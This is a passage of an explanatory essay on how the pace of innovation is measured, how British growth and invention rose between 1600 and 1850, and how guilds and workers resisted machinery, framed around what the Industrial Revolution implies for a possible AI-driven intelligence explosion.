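# Whether technological progress is speeding up or slowing down, and what the Industrial Revolution implies for an intelligence explosion

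## How the pace of innovation is measured

Economists, historians and AI researchers disagree about whether technological progress is speeding up or slowing down, and about what the Industrial Revolution implies for artificial intelligence (AI). The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, when machines, factories and coal took over work that people had done by hand. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (Cowen and Southwood, 2019) puts productivity growth before the Industrial Revolution at well under 1% a year even in the most advanced countries, and the total gain since then at 25-fold or more. Some forecasters treat this acceleration as a precedent for AI, reasoning that growth could speed up many times over again. Sceptics argue that early bursts of invention later stalled because institutions, especially rigid labour institutions,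 resisted change.

The forecasters have in mind an *intelligence explosion*, a sharp acceleration of AI progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* describes it as a runaway feedback loop in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop still better ones. The sceptics' explanation relies on *institutional inertia*, the tendency of laws, organisations, contracts and customs to keep existing ways of working when a better technique is available. They use *labour institutions* to mean guilds, unions, wage agreements, employment law and job demarcation (rules about which trade may do which task).

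### Invention, diffusion and output

People on both sides of the debate may use "progress" to mean invention, diffusion or output growth, and one of these can speed up while another slows down. *Invention* is the creation of a new technique. *Diffusion* is its spread from first use to general use. *Output growth* is the rise in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces, whatever the cause.

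Cowen and Southwood use two examples to show that the cleverness of an invention may have little to do with its effect. Leonardo da Vinci drew a flying machine with flapping wings in 1485, and nothing came of it. The heavy mouldboard plough, a simpler idea, raised the yield of northern Europe's hard soils between the ninth and thirteenth centuries and fed a great many people. They also quote estimates of how long techniques took to reach other countries, which average 130 years for the mechanical spindles of 1779 and 14 years for the mobile phone. Output can also grow fast with hardly any invention when firms in a poorer country take up methods that richer countries have used for decades, which economists call catch-up growth.

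The inertia that the sceptics describe most directly affects diffusion. A guild that bans a machine stops its members from using it, but the machine still exists, and someone in the next town may adopt it. The ban slows invention only indirectly, if would-be inventors see that nobody will be free to use the result and turn to something else. Evidence that a union delayed the use of a technique is therefore not enough to show that it slowed invention.

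### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

The most common measure is *labour productivity*, or output per hour worked. *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, an essay from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, recommends it as the clearest measure but warns that it is an extreme simplification. Statisticians value output in prices, so a rise in demand can look like a rise in output, and a national average can hide industries that are moving in opposite directions. The measure also doesn't show why productivity changed. Output per hour rises when someone invents a better loom, but also when a mill owner buys more looms of the old kind.

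*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is an attempt to separate the two. TFP growth is the output growth that growth in capital and labour does not account for:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)

Economists estimate how strongly output responds to more capital by using the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital. Suppose the capital share is one third, and in one year output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours of labour by 1%. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth in output, labour for about 0.67, and TFP growth for the remaining 1.3 or so. Labour productivity rose by 2% in the same year, so roughly a third of the gain in output per hour came from extra equipment rather than better ways of using it.

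Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it by subtraction, and an error in any of the other figures ends up in it. Assuming a capital share of 40% instead of one third only lowers the 1.3% above to 1.2%, but disputes about output can change the estimate far more. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of China between 1978 and 2004. Bosworth and Collins used official output figures and estimated that Chinese TFP grew 3.6% a year. Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer used a series with higher Chinese output in 1978, which gives TFP growth near zero.

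Even with perfect data, TFP growth would not accurately measure technological progress, as examples from Cowen and Southwood show. If a new painkiller lets more people go to work, output rises, but growth accounting attributes the increase to extra labour. If a hospital buys augmented-reality glasses for its surgeons, the purchase counts as capital investment. In both cases TFP growth understates the contribution of new ideas. It overstates invention when a badly run company hires a consultant and copies what its rivals have done for years, because the resulting gain counts as TFP growth.

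Innovation is also hard to measure because its gains can arrive years later. Cowen and Southwood remark that the output gains of 2018 may come from what people learned in 2004 or even in 1983. The lag is worst for a *general-purpose technology*, such as steam, electricity or computing, which most industries use and which prompts further inventions in them. Economist Impact's *Innovation matters* (2022), a literature review sponsored by Pictet Wealth Management, explains why with the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. Firms that adopt such a technology first spend heavily on new routines and skills, and the benefits show up later, so TFP growth looks too low in the early years and too high afterwards.

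These faults matter less when the question is only whether progress is accelerating. A constant bias raises or lowers measured growth without changing its trend. To explain away a slowdown or speed-up, one has to show that the bias itself changed, and in the right direction. Partly for that reason, Economist Impact still rates TFP growth as probably the best measure for a whole economy.

### Patents, lists and research productivity

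Patents are a more direct measure of invention. Patents per head are easy to compute, but inventors patent only some of what they invent, and much of what they patent has little value. Economist Impact cites a survey in which American manufacturers ranked patents fifth out of six ways to protect an invention, behind secrecy and a head start on competitors. Fewer than 10% of the winners of a yearly award for the top 100 innovations had a patent. In Japan, firms did not use about half of all active patents, and the owners of more than half of those unused patents never intended to use or license them. A change in patent law can also change the number of patents even when the pace of invention stays the same.

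Patent counts can be improved by weighting each patent by its importance, which researchers long measured by counting the later patents that cited it. This works badly over long periods because the American patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) found that Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018. A five-year-old's 2002 patent for a method of swinging on a swing had eleven, several of them from patents on DNA-binding proteins.

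Kelly and colleagues compared the wording of over nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. For each patent, they divided its total similarity to patents from the years after it by its similarity to patents from the five years before it. The ratio is high for a patent that differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Shared words count more if they were rare when the earlier of the two patents appeared, so "alternating current" counts for a lot in Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent. They call the top tenth of all patents "breakthroughs", and their index is the number of breakthroughs in each year.

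As a check, the team looked up about 250 famous patents, which on average scored higher than 74% of all patents, although pasteurisation and Morse code scored in the bottom fifth. The method also undervalues inventions whose influence took a long time to appear, and when patenting becomes fashionable in one field, that field's patents can look influential. The choice of software also matters. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) reports that recent language models match human judgements of similarity significantly better than traditional word-weighting methods, such as the one this index uses.

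Historians can instead list major inventions or inventors. Meisenzahl and Mokyr built a database of 759 British innovators of the Industrial Revolution. A list can include work that nobody patented, but somebody has to decide what belongs on it. Recent inventions have had less time to prove their worth, which biases a list towards the past. ITIF warns of the opposite bias, because new things impress people, while hardly anyone now remembers that the audio cassette was once exciting. It is hard to say which bias is stronger. The historian Anton Howes also describes a "paradox of progress", in which an invention today looks less important than an equally ingenious one did in the past because it affects a smaller part of the economy. Several centuries ago agriculture might have made up 40% of an economy, so a better plough changed a great deal. The largest sector today, finance, accounts for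 22%.

*Research productivity* is the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effective number of researchers in the United States by dividing spending on research and similar intellectual products by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. If technology keeps growing at 2% a year while the effective number of researchers doubles, research productivity halves even though growth has not slowed.

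Research effort is hard to match to its results. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they could not tell whose research to count. They also had to define a single idea, and chose a unit that makes a constant flow of ideas produce a constant percentage growth rate. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Counting each idea as a fixed addition to productivity instead would show a gentler decline in research productivity from the same data.

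### Exponential, additive and hyperbolic growth

*Exponential growth* is growth at a constant percentage rate. *Additive growth* is growth by a constant absolute amount, so the percentage rate falls over time. In *hyperbolic growth*, the percentage rate rises with the level reached, and the formula gives infinity at a finite date. The table compares three series that start at 100 and initially grow at 2% a year. In the hyperbolic series, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the level.

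| Pattern | Growth rate at 200 | Years to reach 200 | Years to reach 400 | Years to reach 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1% | 50 | 150 | 350 |
| Exponential | 2% | about 35 | about 70 | about 105 |
| Hyperbolic | 4% | 25 | 37.5 | about 44 |

The hyperbolic series doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in a little over six, and reaches infinity in year 50. No real quantity can become infinite, so something outside the formula must end the pattern before then. Over the first few years, though, the three series are so close that they would be hard to tell apart in noisy historical data.

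Progress can be steady by one measure and slowing by another. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points every year, the annual gain is constant, but the growth rate falls from 2% at the start to 1% once productivity reaches 200. According to Economist Impact, 1% growth in the American economy in 2020 added about as many goods and services as 4% growth in 1950, because the economy had quadrupled in between. Whether that counts as a slowdown depends on whether one cares about the proportion or the amount.

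### The idea production function

An *idea production function* is an equation that relates the growth rate of technology to research effort and to the level of technology already reached. It offers an account of why technology might follow one of these patterns and not another. The usual version goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, which economists often measure by TFP. *R* is research effort, for example the effective number of researchers. The constant θ (theta) only sets the scale.

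The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort adds to progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve; if it is 0, ideas get no harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is called the *returns to research effort*.

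If R is constant and β is above zero, the term A^(−β) shrinks as A rises, so the growth rate falls. When β is 1, the technology gains the same amount every year, as in the additive series in the table. Progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

If R grows exponentially, technology can grow at a steady rate. The expanding workforce pushes the growth rate up and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas pulls it down, and the two balance when technology grows r times as fast as research effort. If r is 0.5 and the research workforce expands by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. This is why *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* can accept that ideas get harder to find and still deny that stagnation follows. But keeping technology growth steady requires the workforce to keep expanding at the same rate. If workforce growth drops to 1%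 a year, technology growth will eventually fall to 0.5%.

When R grows in proportion to A, technology feeds back into research. Each doubling of A also doubles R, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and divides it by 2^β. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r = 2, and a growth rate of 2% rises to 2.8% after one doubling of technology and 4% after the next, which produces hyperbolic growth. If the exponents are swapped, then r = 0.5, and the growth rate falls from 2% to 1.4% and then to 1%. The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1 and falls if r is below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models AI that improves AI in this way. It holds computing power fixed and assumes that research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software, so the returns to research determine whether progress accelerates.

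The threshold of 1 applies to that set-up and can differ in others. Erdil and colleagues model an economy that reinvests part of its output in capital, which also serves as the research input. Growth in that economy becomes hyperbolic once the sum of r and capital's exponent in the production function exceeds 1. If that exponent is one third, r only has to exceed two thirds.

The equation also has less evidence behind it than its frequent use suggests. When Erdil and colleagues fitted it to American TFP, they could not reject the hypothesis that measured research effort had no effect. TFP and measured research effort are both poor proxies for what they stand for, so this result hardly shows that research is useless. But it does mean that an r fitted to a whole economy deserves little trust, and that the equation is safer for sorting explanations than for forecasting.

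Much of the historical dispute then becomes a question of how better techniques fed back into research effort, R, in each period. They can increase research effort by feeding a larger population, some of whom invent things, or by making a country rich enough to train engineers and pay for laboratories. If AI systems take over research, better techniques add to the research workforce directly. An institution that breaks one of these links can slow growth even where good ideas are still plentiful, because it moves the economy back towards a constant R.

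## Britain from 1760 to 1850: how fast innovation and growth rose

In the mid-twentieth century, historians usually held that the British economy took off suddenly in the late eighteenth century. Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index of British industrial output had its turning point around 1770, the year James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny, a machine that let one person spin sixteen or more threads at once. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated national income for the same period and found that income per person began to rise quickly towards the end of the eighteenth century. Walt Rostow's *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) generalised this view into a theory that every country that industrialises passes through a short "take-off".

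### From take-off to gradual growth

C. Knick Harley and Nicholas Crafts overturned this view in the 1980s, largely by changing the weight given to each industry. Hoffmann had no figures for many industries, so he assumed that they grew at the average rate of those he could measure. This in effect doubled the weights of cotton and iron, which he could measure, from 6% to 12% of industrial output each. Cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, or roughly 7% a year, so cotton's extra weight alone would add about 0.4 percentage points to the annual growth of industry. Most other industries grew by between 40% and 200% over the same period, or about 0.8% to 2.5% a year.

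After correcting the weights, Harley estimated in 1982 that British industry grew 1.5% to 1.7% a year from 1770 to 1815 and around 3% a year from 1815 to 1841. National income per person grew more slowly, at 0.33% a year in the first period and 0.86% in the second. Even in the 1840s, cotton, iron and steam made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing. Crafts and Harley restated the case for slow growth in 1992, attributing only about a third of a percentage point of annual growth before about 1825 to rising productivity.

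Famous inventions could have so little effect on national productivity because they raised it in only a small part of the economy. National productivity growth is roughly the sum of each sector's productivity growth multiplied by its share of output. Suppose a sector with 10% of output raises its productivity by 3% a year while productivity in the rest of the economy stays flat. National productivity then grows by 0.3% a year. The sector's productivity doubles in under 24 years, but national productivity rises by only about 7%. If the sector later expands to 30% of output, national growth triples to 0.9% a year, although nobody is innovating faster than before. National growth can therefore accelerate decades after the acceleration in invention that caused it.

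Critics thought Crafts and Harley had defined the modern part of the economy too narrowly. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that the estimates left out industries such as glass, pottery and chemicals, where techniques had changed a great deal, and that many small innovative firms left no records. Crafts had also assumed that services grew no faster than industry. Peter Temin argued that if only cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have imported most other manufactured goods, yet it exported many of them, from silverware to soap. Crafts and Harley answered with a model of trade in which a country with a fast-growing population and limited farmland exports many kinds of manufactures to pay for food. The model shows that progress could have been narrow despite Britain's varied exports, but doesn't establish that it was.

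### When productivity growth began

If growth during the Industrial Revolution was slower than historians had believed, Britain must already have been fairly rich when the revolution began. Stephen Broadberry and co-authors estimated output per person back to 1270 and found slow but steady growth from the start. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, cites this work as evidence that output per person roughly doubled between the late Middle Ages and about 1700. Some of that gain may have come from more capital or more days of work, though.

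Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to isolate productivity. They worked from wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured series for such a long period. The simplest version of their method uses this formula:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

*W* is the real wage, *A* is productivity, *Z* is the fixed amount of land and *L* is the number of workers. The exponent α (alpha) measures how strongly output depends on land. When the population grows, each worker has less land and the wage falls. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of workers halves the wage. If the wage falls by less than half, productivity must have risen.

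To estimate α, Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death of 1348, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Plagues between 1300 and 1450 halved the English population, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown over that period, wages would have been higher in 1630 for the same population. Over the rest of the seventeenth century, wages rose above what the earlier relationship between population and wages predicted.

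A fuller version of the model, which includes capital, gives zero productivity growth until 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The early start looks solid, because when the team estimated the date from the data, allowing any date between 1550 and 1800, every variant of the model strongly favoured 1600. Occupational records also suggest an early start. In the Cambridge database described in *Did the British Industrial Revolution occur in the 17th century?*, manufacturing, mining and construction grew from under 30% of employment in 1600 to over 40% in 1700, then stayed between 42% and 47% until the Second World War.

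The later acceleration is less certain. Bouscasse and colleagues set the second break at 1810 in advance, and their 95% ranges for productivity growth before and after it overlap (1% to 4% and 3% to 8% per decade). The size of the acceleration also depends on whether they let the economy's dependence on land (α) change. They estimate that α fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860, as coal replaced energy from fields and forests. If they hold α constant instead, their estimate of productivity growth after 1800 rises from 5% to 16% per decade. With the old dependence on land, the rapid population growth of the time should have made wages collapse, so only a huge rise in productivity could explain why they rose. The 5% estimate treats the falling dependence on land as a change in the structure of the economy. New techniques made that change possible, so the estimate leaves out part of what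 most people would call technological progress.

Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* describes a sharper break, in which England's efficiency growth rose from near zero to nearly 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800. Clark's long productivity series combines wages, rents and the returns on capital. If all of these can rise together, the economy must be getting more out of the same inputs. But the series implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Robert Allen estimated that productivity in farming alone rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850. Clark himself said the earlier swings in the series would be "quite inexplicable" if they were real. The series is therefore poor evidence of how much growth came before 1800.

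The table converts the main estimates to annual rates. The last row uses the Maddison Project's figures for output per person, as *How the Railroad Transformed Britain and Enabled Global Economic Growth* reports them.

| Estimate | Earlier growth | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| Harley, income per person | 0.33% (1770–1815) | 0.86% (1815–1841) |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity | 0.2% (1600–1800) | 0.5% (1810–1860) |
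| The same, with the role of land held constant | 0.3% (1600–1800) | 1.5% (after 1800) |
| Clark, efficiency | near zero (before 1800) | near 1% (within about 50 years) |
| Maddison Project, output per person | 0.5% (1650–1830) | 1.2–1.4% (after 1830) |

All five rows show growth at least doubling in the first half of the nineteenth century, though none shows growth that would be fast today. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (2026) that the British economy grew by 2.3% a year in its strongest years, when Charles Dickens and Karl Marx were writing in London. The American economy averaged 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2025. Both figures are for total output, which includes the effect of population growth. The comparison weakens the idea of an explosive Industrial Revolution, but it doesn't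 show how much growth had risen. Forecasters who use the period as a precedent for AI can point to a large change in the growth rate, spread over several generations.

### The record of invention

Invention sped up earlier and much more sharply than output. England's patent law dated from 1624, but according to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain research, the authorities granted an average of only seven patents a year until the 1750s. By the 1840s they were granting about 500 a year. *England's Age of invention* (Sullivan 1989) dates the break to 1757. Patenting grew by about 0.5% a year before then and about 3.6% a year afterwards, doubling about every 20 years. On the Maddison figures, growth in output per person picked up about 70 years after the break.

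Patents are an imperfect measure of British innovation, partly because they were expensive and hard to obtain. Mokyr (2020) notes in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?* that some inventors won prizes or pensions instead, and that others refused on principle to restrict the use of their inventions. He also doubts that the patent law caused the surge, since it had been in force for more than a century without any upward trend in patents.

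The surge in invention reached well beyond cotton and steam. Sullivan (1990), in *The Revolution of Ideas*, found a good deal of inventive activity in industries that historians don't usually associate with technical advance, and concluded that there was probably no single leading sector. This supports the view of Berg, Hudson and Temin that invention was broad. It is weaker evidence against Crafts and Harley's view of output, because these industries may have taken decades to use the new ideas.

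A simple count of patents also gives a perpetual-motion machine the same weight as James Watt's steam engine. *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2021) corrects for this by ranking all 13,070 English patents from 1700 to 1850 by importance. It counts how often each patent appeared in the engineering and legal literature of the time and in ten modern reference books, and how often its inventor appeared in nine biographical dictionaries and similar lists. It adjusts these counts for the decade and the industry and combines them into one score. Watt's separate condenser, which cut the fuel consumption of steam engines, ranked first.

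Nuvolari and colleagues treat the top 0.5% of patents as *macroinventions*, Mokyr's term for radical new ideas without a clear precedent, and the rest as *microinventions*, the small steps that improve and adapt existing techniques. By 1800, more than half of the period's macroinventions had appeared, but only 16% of its microinventions. Macroinventions arrived more or less at random around a slowly changing trend, while microinventions came in clusters and their number rose and fell with national output.

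The ranking relies partly on hindsight, and it omits inventions never patented in Britain, such as the spinning mule. But it can still help test whether the burst of invention faded. Of the roughly 65 macroinventions, 34 date from before 1800 and about 31 from the next half-century. Under a looser definition, the top 1% of patents, 59 of about 131 came before 1800 and about 72 came after. Breakthroughs continued after 1800, though they became a much smaller share of all patents because minor patents multiplied.

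The gap between the two kinds of invention also helps explain why output lagged. Edmund Cartwright's power loom was a working prototype, but its defects kept most weavers from using it. It raised productivity substantially only after Thomas Johnson and then Richard Roberts improved it. Nuvolari and colleagues report that economic historians now generally see the faster productivity growth from the early 1820s as the delayed effect of eighteenth-century macroinventions. The team classifies 38% of the macroinventions before 1800 as labour-saving, compared with 15% of all patents, although the patentees seldom gave saving labour as their aim.

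### Coal, steam, iron and machine tools

Several of the new techniques made one another cheaper or better. The best-known example starts in the coal mines, which flooded as miners dug deeper. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 could pump out the water, which let miners reach deeper seams and kept coal cheap. The engine burned a lot of coal, but coal cost little at the mine. Ironmasters learned to smelt ore with coke, a fuel made from coal, so they no longer depended on charcoal from woodland. Cheaper iron then went into more engines, and later into the rails and locomotives that carried coal across the country.

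*Explaining Britain's Industrial Revolution* describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle: cheap fuel encouraged firms to buy machines, and the machines increased demand for fuel. *The Industries That Built British Railroads* adds that coal alone could not have transformed the economy without engines to turn it into motion and iron to build them. The energy figures that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce are consistent with such a cycle. Coal use in England and Wales grew by about 1.0% a year from 1700 to 1750, 2.2% from 1750 to 1800 and 2.9% from 1800 to 1850. This acceleration resembles hyperbolic growth, except that coal use had grown faster between 1560 and 1700, at about 1.8% a year, than it did in the following fifty years. Coal already supplied half of all energy by 1700, before Newcomen had built his engine, so steam power cannot explain how coal first became important.

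Machine tools, which cut metal to shape, formed a second loop. John Wilkinson's boring machine of 1774 cut cylinders accurately enough for Watt's pistons to fit them closely, and steam engines could drive boring machines. Lathes improved in a similar way. A screw-cutting lathe copies the motion of a screw inside it, so errors in that screw reappear in its products. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay corrected such errors, fitted the improved screws to new lathes, and used those lathes to make even better screws. Roberts and Joseph Whitworth, who had both worked for him, later built more accurate planing machines and gauges.

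These loops differed from the feedback that produces hyperbolic growth in the idea production function, because that feedback requires research effort to rise in proportion to technology. A better lathe made the next one easier to build, but a person still had to design it. Cheap coal and accurate tools let inventors try more ideas but did not multiply the number of inventors.

The loops also took a long time to affect the whole economy. Watt's engine needed most of a century to have its full effect. Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity before the 1830s. From 1760 to 1800, investment in steam engines contributed about 0.004 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, and improvements to the engines contributed another 0.005. Together they raised output per worker by less than half of one per cent over those 40 years. Each contribution reached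 about 0.2 points a year only after 1850, when high-pressure engines had become efficient and common in factories and on railways. For railways at their peak in the mid-nineteenth century, Crafts put the total at 0.26 points a year, or about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity.

### Why growth did not fall back

The sceptics' claim that early bursts of progress later stalled fits the centuries before 1760 well. *The secret cause of the industrial revolution*, published in the magazine Works in Progress, reports that incomes in Sweden and Portugal were lower in 1800 than in 1550, that Italy declined for centuries after the Renaissance, and that the Dutch golden age gave way after 1680 to more than a century of near-stagnation. In Britain, by contrast, growth in output per person rose after 1830 and stayed near its new level for the rest of the century, according to the Maddison figures.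 Productivity growth did slow after about 1870, but that was more than a hundred years after patenting had taken off.

Mokyr names three brakes that had held back earlier economies. One was population growth, which used up the gains from better techniques. Bouscasse and colleagues find that this brake worked very slowly in England. After a plague, the population would have taken between 116 and 354 years to recover half its losses, depending on whether the model allows for changes in days worked. A period of high wages could therefore last for centuries before population growth ended it. The brake weakened further as production came to depend less on land. In their model, productivity growth of 6% per decade would eventually have raised real wages fourfold under the old dependence on land and 19-fold under that of 1860.

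Mokyr's second brake was that growth from trade and specialisation was fragile. Wealthy regions attracted invaders and greedy rulers. Spanish troops and taxes ruined the southern Netherlands, and the cost of defence left the Dutch Republic with a huge debt. Even in peacetime, further gains from trade become harder to find once a country has specialised in what it does best.

Mokyr gives most of his attention to a third brake, ignorance. People before 1750 invented many useful things, but they rarely knew why their techniques worked. He calls this "a world of engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy". A miller who improved a water wheel by trial and error had no theory to tell him what to try next, so improvement usually stopped. In the eighteenth century, inventors began to draw on experiments, mathematics and natural philosophy, and investigators learned in turn from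 the machines. Water power had improved slowly for almost two thousand years, then suddenly advanced once engineers combined careful experiments with mathematical analysis. Lectures, encyclopedias and societies such as the Society of Arts, founded in 1754, helped spread knowledge between the people who studied nature and the people who made things.

*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2025) is the first statistical test of this explanation. Propositional knowledge covers how the world works, and prescriptive knowledge covers how to do things. Koschnick used a language model trained on historical text to analyse about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles in that period averaged 55 words and served as short summaries. For each title, he estimated how innovative it was and how much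 it drew on the other kind of knowledge. In the early seventeenth century, titles that drew more on the other kind were no more innovative than others, or less so. The relationship turned positive around 1740, shortly before the rise in patents.

Koschnick tested whether a general change in writing style could explain this result. Borrowing from poetry, drama and other unrelated fields showed no such pattern, and the main results held when a language model rewrote all the titles in simpler language. The evidence is still a correlation, and inventive authors may have read more widely. It also does not show that returns to research effort exceed 1, because the two kinds of knowledge can improve each other even if each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

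Mokyr concedes that textiles progressed remarkably with very little science, and that Roberts and several other famous inventors had little or no formal training. The historian Larry Epstein credited technicians who were better informed and moved around more. His explanation is largely compatible with one based on science, because knowledge had to reach skilled workers before it could raise output. In his 2020 paper, Mokyr stresses that Britain had unusually many artisans who could read a design, build it and keep it running, nearly all of them trained through apprenticeship. British mechanics installed and maintained machinery all over the Continent because local firms could not find people who understood it. Mokyr adds that Parliament usually sided with manufacturers against workers who resisted the machines.

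## Guilds, machine breakers and the state: resistance to machinery before 1850

Parliament's support for manufacturers mattered because many people had good reason to resist machinery. A technique that makes a country richer can still ruin those who live by the old one, and if they control a town council or can frighten their neighbours, they may block the new one. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, complained that historians had paid this resistance little attention. In the simplest economic models, workers have no reason to resist, because anyone displaced immediately finds an equally good job.

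### How a minority can block a machine

Mokyr treats some *technological inertia* as useful, because most new techniques fail and a society that tried them all would waste a great deal. Inertia does harm when people who would lose from a good technique use politics to stop it. In a market, a weaver can refuse to buy a power loom but can't stop a nearby mill from buying one, so opponents of a machine have to use politics or force.

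Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, writes society's decision about a new technique as a weighted sum:

G = α × G_M + β × G_D + (1 − α − β) × G_V

*G_M* is the market's decision, *G_D* is the decision of some authority (a parliament, a court, even a violent mob) and *G_V* is the result of a popular vote. The weights α and β are roughly the shares of cases that the market and the authority decide. Opponents of a machine can lobby the authority, or they can try to lower α, so that fewer techniques reach the market without permission. Lowering α is more valuable to them because it spares them from fighting each new machine separately.

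A small group can win such a fight even when it stands to lose less than everyone else would gain. Suppose a new ribbon loom would save each of a town's 10,000 customers 2 shillings a year, or £1,000 in all, but cost 50 master weavers £12 a year each, or £600 in all. The town would be £400 a year better off with the loom. But the weavers know one another, and a £100 campaign against it would cost them only £2 each. Few customers would give up a day's work to campaign for 2 shillings, especially since they would get the cheaper ribbon even if they left the campaigning to others. In theory, the customers could pay the weavers £600 a year and still gain. Mokyr thinks direct compensation is rare because it is hard to identify the losers and measure their losses, and because the gainers would have to organise to pay.

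The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of national decline on this imbalance. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he argued that groups defending a narrow interest form slowly but seldom dissolve, so a country that stays peaceful and stable accumulates them. They slow the adoption of new techniques until a war or revolution destroys them. Britain fits the theory poorly, because it industrialised in the eighteenth century after several generations without a successful revolution or foreign conquest. Stability may help such groups form, but they also need an authority to enforce their demands.

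Skilled workers have more reason to resist than most owners of machinery. When steam replaced water power, Lancashire mill owners lost the value of their riverside sites but could buy steam engines and share in the profits. A craftsman of 50 can't sell his skill and buy another. *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) models an economy in which people with threatened skills vote for policies that prevent growth, if nobody can buy their votes.

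In a simplified example, workers vote on whether to ban a new technique. Careers last 40 years, with equal numbers of workers at every stage, and all of them know the old technique. Learning the new one takes five years without pay and then raises earnings by 25%. If the new technique is allowed, anyone who stays with the old one earns 30% less. A worker with *N* years left earns *N* years of present pay under a ban, or 1.25 × (*N* − 5) by retraining, so retraining is better than a ban only if *N* is above 25. The 62.5% of workers with less time left therefore vote for the ban, although everyone starting a career would be better off without it. Those with 12 to 25 years left would retrain if the ban failed, but they still prefer the ban.

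Krusell and Ríos-Rull (1996), in *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth*, found that an economy in which incumbents can outlaw new techniques goes through long cycles. Incumbents keep new techniques illegal until they leave the economy. A new technique then enters, and those who profit from it become the next incumbents. The history of printing looks a little like this cycle. In the 1460s the scribes' guilds fought the printing press and soon lost. The printers then formed their own guilds, which Mokyr blames for freezing the design of the press until the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1772, the master printers of Basel stopped Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

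The historian of technology Donald Cardwell observed that no society had stayed highly inventive for long, a pattern that Mokyr calls *Cardwell's Law*. Mokyr explains it by the same process, in which success creates people with a stake in the status quo, so progress in any one country is temporary and vulnerable. However, the law generalises from a few countries, and a leader can also lose its lead because others copy it.

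### Guilds

A craft guild was an association of the masters of one trade, usually in one town, with a legal right to regulate it. In Mokyr's account, guilds controlled prices, procedures and participation. Fixed prices stopped an inventor from underselling his rivals. Rules on procedure, often introduced to protect quality, specified exactly how to make a product. Limits on participation kept out outsiders and their ideas, and long apprenticeships taught newcomers the established way of working. Mokyr considers control over participation perhaps the most effective of the three at slowing innovation in the long run.

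Guilds could get governments to enforce their wishes. When a Nuremberg coppersmith improved the lathe in 1561, the turners' guild had the city council make him promise not to sell it outside his craft. The ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once, met opposition across much of Europe. According to Karl Marx's *Capital* (1867), Cologne banned the loom in 1676, and the emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685. He repeated the edict in 1719, probably because people were ignoring it. Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765. Basel, which was outside the emperor's control, adopted it in the late 1660s and grew into a major centre of ribbon making.

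Larry Epstein defended the guilds, arguing that they passed technical knowledge between generations through apprenticeship and that their secrecy protected inventors' property. Mokyr accepts the point about training, though he thinks guilds could train people and still be hostile to new methods, and he calls the claim about secrecy controversial. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) is much more critical. In her account, guilds lost power as industry moved to the countryside, where no city could fully enforce its rules because producers from many other cities wanted to work there too. Competition from guild-free rural producers then weakened the guilds in the towns. Amsterdam, Europe's greatest trading city, barred merchant guilds, and Leiden, the greatest Dutch textile city, abolished its craft guilds.

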